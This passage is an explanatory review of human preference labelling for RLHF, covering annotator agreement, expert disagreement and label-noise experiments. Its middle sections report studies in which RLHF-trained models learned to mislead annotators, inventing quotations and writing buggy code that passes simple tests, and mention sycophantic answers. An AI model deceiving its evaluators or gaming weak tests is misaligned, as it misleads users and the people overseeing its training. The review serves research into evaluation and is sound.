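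Agreement rates also depend on which annotators and items are kept. Stiennon and colleagues kept only annotators who agreed with the researchers often enough during training, and later fired the weakest. Some datasets drop items that annotators disagreed on. The public version of HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, leaves out the items on which annotators differed most, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

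Kappa also depends on how often each label occurs. If 95% of answers were safe, two people who labeled at random in those proportions would agree about 90% of the time, so an agreement rate of 95% would give a kappa of only 0.47. When annotators use a scale, researchers often report a weighted kappa, which counts a gap of two steps as four times as serious as a gap of one. Zhang and colleagues give values of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, including the items that the public version omits.

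### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = ½ · (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1))

InstructGPT's 72.6% therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, and Anthropic's 63% to about 75%. The equation also has a second solution. For InstructGPT, it is that annotators are right 16% of the time and agree just as often because they make many of the same mistakes.

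It is a strong assumption that annotators' errors are independent, but some published figures allow a rough check. When several of Stiennon and colleagues' annotators judged the same comparison, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. Independent errors, equally common on every comparison, would have produced about 78%. If everyone had agreed on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, the majority would have matched the researchers no more often than a single annotator did. Much of the disagreement in that project therefore behaved like random error, although such figures have a margin of error of a few percentage points.

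The assumption fails for Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. If authors and annotators had aimed at the same right answers and made independent errors, they would have agreed about 47% of the time on stories and 53% on summaries. They agreed 44% of the time on stories, within the five-point margin of error, but only 38% on summaries, less often than the annotators agreed with one another. The annotators seem to have shared a standard that the authors did not. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators were checking for copied text as a shortcut, which would explain the difference. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators more closely, and the gap disappeared in their study.

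An agreement rate is weak evidence of accuracy unless annotators make their errors independently. Two people who choose different answers can't both be right, so with 72.6% agreement their average accuracy is at most 86%. It could be as low as 14%, because they could be wrong every time they agree. Comparing annotators with researchers doesn't solve this problem if the researchers miss the same bugs.

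### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

Experts can disagree with each other, even though hiring them is the obvious way to reduce errors that crowdworkers share. MultiPref had two crowdworkers and two screened experts judge every item. On 50.1% of items, the two experts disagreed about whether A was better, B was better or the answers were tied.

Jha then measured how often the two pools chose opposite winners. The result depends heavily on the rule for settling splits, because a pool of two people who disagree has no majority. Counting every split as a tie gives opposite winners on 2.5% of items. The rule Jha used to rank models, which favors A over B and B over a tie, gives 29.8%.

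The main analysis avoids the problem by using only the 2,885 items on which both pools were unanimous. Experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2% of these, or about 265 items. The 2.5% figure is those same items as a share of the whole dataset. On MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 such items.

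Chua and colleagues' Malaysian results also seem to depend on ties. Participants accepted answer B slightly more often than answer A, yet A counts as the winner on 57 prompts and B on only 36, which suggests that their method for breaking ties favored A.

Experts and crowdworkers can choose opposite winners by chance, even if they apply the same standards. If four interchangeable annotators each pick the better of two answers 82% of the time and are split into two pairs, the pairs will choose opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where both are unanimous. Shuffling MultiPref's annotators between the pools and recounting would show how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise.

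Despite these differences, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Errors in opposite directions cancel out over thousands of comparisons, and most of the models were far enough apart that the remaining errors didn't change their order. Jha warns against relying on this agreement in rankings. Changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. With the same shifts and ten evenly spaced models, the probability of such a change would be 86%, though this figure is extrapolated from only six models.

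Jha also conjectures that differences between annotator pools affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual labels. This may overstate the contrast, since random differences would partly cancel out in a reward model too.

Some evidence suggests that crowd and expert judgments differ systematically. Jha had three AI raters judge a sample of the same comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 points. An AI rater's reported agreement with people therefore depends partly on which people the developer hired. Jha could not explain the pattern. *Whose Gold?* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who plans to release the code once a venue accepts the paper, so these results still need replication.

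### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree better in a field with professional standards and high stakes. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four chatbots to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

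Jafari and colleagues report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and anything below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly the chatbot states its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while another gave 3s, 4s and 5s. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second rated 4. In later interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

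On this factor, Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was −0.20. A constant difference in severity between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater always gave 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rated any answer above another. The negative value alone therefore doesn't support Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others tended to score it low.

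If annotators compared answers instead of scoring them, a constant difference in severity would not affect their choices. The psychiatrists did not compare answers, so their figures do not show how often they would have preferred different ones. The strict psychiatrist's scores would have been little help in choosing between two answers, because in about 85% of random pairs both would have received a 2.

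Differences in severity don't explain all of the low reliability. On six of the eight factors, reliability was poor even though the average scores of the most and least lenient psychiatrists were within 0.75 points of each other. Part of the reason may be that the answers were similar in quality. When answers are similar, little of the variation in scores can come from them, so the intraclass correlation is low even if raters nearly agree. In this study, individual scores differed from the three-person average by about half a point.

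The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points for each) and least about answers on ADHD (0.46). Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and differ over how directive a chatbot should be. The interviews support this. One psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, another whether it would keep the person talking and lead them to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture. However, people may find principled explanations for scores they have already given. The study also can't show how stable the scores were, because none of the three rated the same answer twice.

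Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help. They argue that when experts talk until they agree, their agreement may measure the group's conformity. The same doubt applies to the 95% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues' researchers reached after discussion. Readers cannot tell from the figure whether the researchers agreed because some pointed out facts that others had missed or because they settled on a common taste.

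### Length, format and unclear requests

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the comparisons. They used MultiPref and the full HelpSteer2 data, and set aside cases where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators still disagreed about the better answer on 39% of items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all items in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

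In samples of these disagreements, three of the researchers recorded every cause that seemed to apply:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One unclear request was for the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. The first answer described the server's virtues in the first person, while the second printed a database prompt and waited for a command. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

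Annotators' judgments of refusals can depend on their values as well as their tastes. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet or reject the idea. They also disagreed about which of two refusals was better. Zhang and colleagues found this second cause of disagreement in 20% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample.

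Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from annotators' errors. This is plausible for everyday requests, but their method probably undercounts errors. Their taxonomy has no category for careless clicks, because a researcher can't detect them from the text. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so the researcher can record that difference as the cause. Stiennon and colleagues' majority votes behaved as they would if disagreements were random errors, which suggests that careless errors are common in at least some projects.

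Errors that nobody notices are even harder to count. If an answer contains a hidden bug that the researchers also miss, they will attribute the annotators' disagreement to polish or detail. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about what caused the disagreements, with a kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets.

### People who disagree with themselves

Asking the same person twice, as Liu and colleagues proposed, helps distinguish mistakes from personal taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the person may also have had no preference to begin with. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can change their answers.

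The first test uses PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. When the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the exchange was identical but the scores differed by 15 points or more. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot. For instance, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to problems such as careless reading and one to a real but unsettled view.

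These counts don't measure how common empty labels are, because they include only inconsistent cases, 44 in total. The sorting also depends mostly on the topic of the exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that a greeting gives people nothing to prefer, so any inconsistency about a greeting counts as a missing preference. Because PRISM uses scores, some of the inconsistency may come from the scale. An annotator who scored a greeting at 10 and later at 100 might still have preferred it to a rude reply both times.

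The second test used PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found that similar prompts received scores at least 15 points apart in 36% of cases, but that figure includes some pairs in which one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

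Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators had rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers see this as evidence that inconsistency is a systematic error and not random noise. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep the harshest raters. It would then change the verdicts without making them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not help.

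### When the instructions settle the question

Developers use agreement to decide whom to hire, whom to keep and which labels to accept. The labeling company Scale AI, working for Ziegler and colleagues, first had a few trusted annotators label a large set of comparisons and kept the comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these into freelancers' work and dropped people who got too many wrong. Such a test can catch careless workers but is less useful for finding people who can handle difficult comparisons, because the trusted annotators are likely to have disagreed on those, which would keep them out of the test.

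Stiennon and colleagues relied more on training. They explained their own choices to new annotators, answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls about disagreements. They also had annotators write down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. This last step could reduce real errors, since it gives annotators information they would otherwise lack. Explaining the researchers' choices could also reduce errors, or it could just teach annotators the researchers' taste.

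Ji and colleagues went further with BeaverTails. Their contractor chose 70 people from a pool of about 200, all of whom had matched the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test. The team then audited at least 10% of each batch of labels and required 90% agreement with its own judgments. It rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

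Ji and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a change in the task. At first, annotators judged whether an answer was safe and ranked it against others in a single step. Under the new procedure, they checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm, before ranking it. A checklist should reduce slips, because annotators are less likely to forget a category listed on the form.

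But the early disagreements were largely about what "harmless" meant. The annotators and the research team differed over whether a false answer counts as harmful, and over how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalization. The instructions settled both questions by classing strong political opinions as unsafe, and false statements as unsafe only if they concern safety, law or morality. An answer that confused the events of January 6 with a Ukrainian election therefore counted as safe. Annotators who followed these rules would agree with the team more often, even if they thought the rules were wrong.

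Such rules are reasonable because a developer has to decide how its chatbot should discuss gun control, and a written policy is easier to criticize than the average opinion of 70 contractors. The higher agreement rate shows that annotators are applying the policy, but it is not evidence that the policy is right. Ji and colleagues did not insist on 100% agreement, partly because it would have been unrealistic and partly because it might have added more of the research team's own biases.

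The gains also didn't extend to every kind of label. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, crowdworkers agreed on 82% of safety labels, but on only 62% of comparisons for helpfulness and 61% for harmlessness. Agreement on harmlessness was low even though annotators had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, which settled some of the comparisons in advance.

The instructions for judging helpfulness could have created a systematic error. They told annotators to ignore correctness and, when two answers seemed about equally helpful, to prefer the more persuasive, specific and credible one. If every annotator had followed that rule perfectly, they would have agreed more often, but they would also have preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

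## How well annotators judge when the right answer is known

Annotators can all agree and still be wrong, so researchers measure their accuracy on tasks with an answer key that the annotators can't see. For RLHF, the most important result is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that annotators approve. The higher it is, the more reward a policy can get from answers that only look right, such as code with a hidden bug.

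In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how well annotators judged a model's answers against known correct ones, before and after RLHF, to see whether training made the answers better or only more convincing.

### Two tasks with an answer key

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of nearly 4,000 words. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

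For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. These readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programs, the researchers hired 10 students with Python experience, mostly in computer science and electronic engineering. The students had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. The researchers had first run a trial round and dropped 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers for problems such as blindly agreeing with the model, carelessness or submitting verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's.

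The policies were open models with seven billion parameters, small even for 2024. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading policy, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on earlier arguments about such questions, and the other on general preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Annotators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers matched this by giving a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't.

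| Task and reward | Change in approval | Annotators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena labels | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three versions. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a shift in which questions it got wrong.

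In the first version, annotators were wrong more than half the time after the model was trained with RLHF, partly because an "unsure" verdict counted as a rejection, and so as an error whenever the answer was right. But even before RLHF, annotators who had passed a screening misjudged about four in ten answers to reading questions and three in ten programs.

After training, the reading policy made up more convincing evidence. On a question about funding open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the annotator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model often undermined its own arguments, for instance by defending one answer and then arguing for the other.

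### A program that passed inspection

One of the programming problems gives a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a series of queries. Each query specifies a stretch of the list from position l to position r. The program must print 1 if the whole list could be rearranged so that this stretch adds up to zero, and 0 otherwise. A short program can solve this by counting the 1s and −1s once, then checking for each query that the stretch has an even length and that the list has enough of each number to fill half of it.

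The trained policy's program sorts the queries by where they end and goes through the list, keeping a running total. For each query, it adds up the first r + 1 numbers, subtracts the number at position l, and prints 1 if the result is zero. This has almost nothing to do with the question, because it ignores rearrangement. The program prints its results in sorted order instead of the queries' original order. Because it always needs one number beyond the end of the stretch, it prints 0 for any stretch that reaches the end of the list.

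A very small test exposes the last fault. When the list is 1, −1 and the query covers both positions, the sum is already zero, so the right answer is 1, but the program prints 0.

The program passed 26.8% of the official tests and every test that the annotator wrote. It prints 0 in so many cases that tests whose right answer is 0 will often miss the fault. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem was also wrong, though it passed 58.3% of the official tests. Its error was easy to find by reading the code, because the logic was in a small function called "check", which checked only the two ends of the stretch.

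Wen and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, but incorrect programs from the trained policy generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching than those from the initial model. Annotators who couldn't follow the code tested it instead, and training had rewarded the policy for passing simple tests.

### Errors that annotators share

Wen and colleagues checked whether their two-test reward for programming resembled human judgment. An annotator's verdict on a program had a correlation of 0.59 with the reward, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. Two annotators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other.

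These figures can be used to check whether annotators made the same mistakes, which agreement rates alone cannot show. If annotators resembled one another only because each was partly right, and their errors were independent, the correlation between two of them would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual figure was more than twice that, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Relying on a couple of easy tests would explain much of the overlap. A majority vote would have helped much less here than it did with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

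Time pressure may have contributed to the errors. Reading 4,000 words takes about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary pace, so nobody could read a whole passage in three minutes, and annotators had to search it for support or trust the argument. The results therefore describe people in a hurry, although Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback companies collect comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on each judgment. Time pressure doesn't explain why errors increased after the policy was trained, because the time limits stayed the same. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

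Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two versions and for nine of the ten programmers, so the increase wasn't due to just a few people. With so few programmers, their result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues did not compare students with professional developers, so the size of the effect on more experienced reviewers is unknown.

The annotators' stated confidence is harder to interpret, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. Readers more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model had been trained. The programmers mostly claimed no more than 75% confidence, although the payment scheme encouraged them to claim certainty. A correct verdict at full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1, while "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea whether an answer was right would have averaged $5 by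 guessing and claiming to be certain.

### The missing story

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with rewards only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness then rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had before. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. It remains unclear whether the rewards in ordinary RLHF are as flawed.

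Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the reading experiment was highly unusual. The reward models scored arguments about a passage without seeing the passage, and the policy saw only its opening, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question.

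Under those conditions, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so the policy could raise its score only by arguing more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed the version that used Chatbot Arena labels. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced the old policy with a newer one that could handle long texts, and had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

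The repair changed several things. The new instructions also told the reward model not to trust quotations that did not match the passage, which removes much of the benefit of inventing them. When Chandna and colleagues kept the other changes but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new prompts explain why accuracy stopped falling.

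The researchers had the computing budget to rerun only one of the three versions, and they didn't repeat the human study. Nobody has measured how often people would approve the 28% of answers that the repaired policy still gets wrong. The policy could be more accurate overall but also more convincing when it is wrong.

In an earlier posting of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either, and that many companies shorten texts because they lack the computing power to train on long ones. The first point reasonably defends withholding the passage from the reward model, which was meant to stand in for a hurried annotator. It doesn't justify withholding it from the policy, because doing so doesn't correspond to any human weakness.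 The original paper described the setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

The programming experiment provides stronger evidence. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. A larger limitation is that the researchers designed the reward to copy a weakness they had already seen in their annotators. The experiment therefore shows how a policy responds to such a reward, but not that a reward model trained on real labels would acquire the same weakness.

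The critique does not affect the human measurements. The annotators had the full passage or could run the code, and they still approved a large share of wrong answers. It remains uncertain how often normal training produces answers that exploit this weakness. It seems most likely where the policy can't yet solve the problem and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is unusual for reading questions but plausible for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

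### Confident wording and agreeable answers

Annotators who can't check an answer have to judge it by something else, such as its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook factual errors. They told chatbots of that period to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. One group looked for specific errors, another scored overall quality, and a third scored how assertive each answer was.

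The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the normal tone, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

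The researchers' own judgments are an imperfect answer key. They knew what they were testing, and an assertive tone is easy to recognize even without seeing the instruction that produced it. The tasks were also everyday ones (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), so a crowdworker with a search engine could have checked many of the claims.

Hosking and colleagues also found a high correlation (0.68) between assertiveness and overall quality scores. This doesn't show that tone caused the scores, because good answers may simply sound more confident. The experiment with the hidden instructions, which is better evidence, found that refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals much more than factual errors.

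A checklist of errors doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues planted some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked them as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the request. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced how they judged individual errors.

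Early evidence suggests that training passes the bias on. Llama 2, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways. The annotators in Wen and colleagues' reading task showed the same tendency more recently. The arguments that misled them were more consistent and seemed better supported, even though the evidence was often false.

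Answers that agree with the user can also sway annotators. Wen and colleagues cite Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers of this kind, but note that the human part of that study used answers from a model explicitly instructed to deceive. It therefore shows that people can fall for deliberate flattery of their beliefs, but not how often they fall for flattery from a model without such instructions. Shapira and colleagues' 2026 tests don't settle this either, because they used reward models and no human judges.

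### What experts add

Wen and colleagues' results with programmers show that the simplest response, hiring people who can check the answer, isn't enough even with screening and the right tools. Half the candidates had failed the trial round, and the rest could run any program they liked. But running a program reveals only the bugs that the chosen inputs trigger, and they wrote two or three tests where the official set had 34. An expert who works the same way will miss the same bugs. Longer deadlines help only if annotators use the time to test unusual inputs or trace the logic, and a flat fee per item gives them little reason to do so.

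For other material, subject knowledge makes a large difference. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions about images, including college-level questions in 30 subjects. The researchers sampled ten responses per question from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept one whose final answer matched the key and one whose didn't. Experts in each subject then read the reasoning behind the matching answers and found flaws in so many that the researchers discarded 40% of the samples.

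An automatic check of the final answer would have accepted all of these. A model can therefore earn a verifiable reward for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and here expert annotators supplied information that the answer key did not contain. However, there was no answer key for the reasoning, so the 40% doesn't measure how many flaws the experts missed or how many sound arguments they rejected. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may make such errors less often.

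Yasunaga and colleagues recruited these experts through the labeling company Surge AI and paid them $250 an hour. Wen and colleagues' annotators could earn at most about $60 an hour if they used all their time and got every item right. At $250 an hour, having one expert spend ten minutes on each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would take 5,500 hours and cost about $1.4 million. Having three experts check every prompt would cost over $4 million. Most university groups could not afford that, though a large developer could.

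The length of the work is a bigger obstacle than the hourly rate. The programs that misled the students had at most 384 tokens, or perhaps 40 lines. A coding model in 2026 can change thousands of lines across many files, and a reviewer has to understand how those changes affect the rest of the code. If a proper review takes a full working day, it costs $2,000 at the same rate, and 33,000 reviews would cost $66 million.

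Spending more on each review also can't guarantee the right verdict. A mathematical proof fails if a single step is false, so a specialist who checks nine-tenths of a long proof may still miss the error. A proof in ordinary prose can't be run like a program. A computer can check it only after someone has translated it into a formal language, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original.

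## What happens when models are trained on noisy or contested labels

In theory, random labeling errors mostly mean that a model needs more data to learn the same thing, while errors that annotators share change what it learns. Researchers can easily test the first prediction by reversing some of the labels in an existing dataset and training a model on the result.

### Reversing labels on purpose

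Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of different sizes on each. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept on held-out comparisons.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
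| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but they measure the share of its peak accuracy that a reward model keeps, which makes the losses look small because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means 63% accuracy, which loses about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Keeping 79% means 55% accuracy, about five points above guessing.

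As the noise increased, the reward models became less certain but did not reverse their preferences. The probability they gave to the better answer moved toward one half, as the formula for flipped labels predicts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern with arbitrary labels. A reward model scored 0.843 on the benchmark RewardBench when trained on the original labels, 0.757 when half were arbitrary (roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter of them), and 0.532 when all were arbitrary.

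In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how label noise affects the policy itself. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as correct. A smaller language model generated pairs of Reddit summaries and chatbot replies, and the gold model labeled the better of each pair. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and measured how often the gold model scored its new answers above those from before training.

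Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training at 45% noise still improved the policy, which beat its starting point more than half the time, but training at 50% noise made it worse.

The steepening makes sense because labels lose their value quickly as the flip rate nears one half. For close comparisons, 100,000 labels at 45% noise are worth about 1,000 clean ones. Gao, Alon and Metzler put the noise in real preference data at 20–40%, which would place some projects near the steep part of the curve. But they count any label that differs from a reference judgment as noise, so their range includes differences of taste.

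Label noise can greatly reduce a policy's performance even when it barely lowers the reward model's accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but policy training also uses the size of the lead, which flipped labels shrink. With 30% of labels reversed, a true lead of 3 points becomes 0.76, so policy training has only a quarter of the original reward difference to work with. The smaller lead may also explain why a stronger KL penalty didn't help in these experiments and sometimes hurt. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several earlier evaluations had already distinguished a reward model's accuracy from the performance of the policy it trains.

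Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three kinds of noise and found that only the noise rate mattered. One kind reversed labels at random, another reversed them more often when the two answers had similar scores, and the third added random error to each answer's score. None consistently favored one kind of wrong answer, so the finding doesn't extend to errors that annotators share. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also tests its corrections by flipping labels at rates of 0, 20 and 40%.

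### Reversing labels that look wrong

Reversing incorrect labels should improve a model, provided that someone can find them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked comparisons by how strongly a group of reward models favored the recorded winner. Training on the bottom 20% made a reward model worse, and reversing their labels improved its accuracy on validation data. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that its model disagreed with, which made up 25% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. On both datasets, DPO produced a better policy from the altered labels than from the originals.

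These results suggest that many human labels are wrong in ways a model can detect. The model compares each label with the general pattern in the data, which works if the pattern is right. But in the hidden-bug example, only 44% of labels favor the correct answer, so a reward model would flag the correct labels as suspicious, and reversing them would leave every label favoring the wrong answer.

### Training on agreement

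Developers could instead drop the comparisons that annotators disagree on. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries. In one comparison, all 22 annotators preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, two summaries of a question about a road trip received 11 votes each.

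Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 from the comparisons with more than one label. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set that matched the original spread gave the highest accuracy, and the low-agreement set gave much lower accuracy than the other three.

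They also checked the reward models' scores against experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each reward model. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
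| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarizer and scored its output with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. The reward model trained on a range of agreement levels produced the best scores before the summarizer began to overfit, and the low-agreement one produced the worst. The high-agreement reward model didn't improve scores on two of the three versions of ROUGE, even though it had predicted people's choices well.

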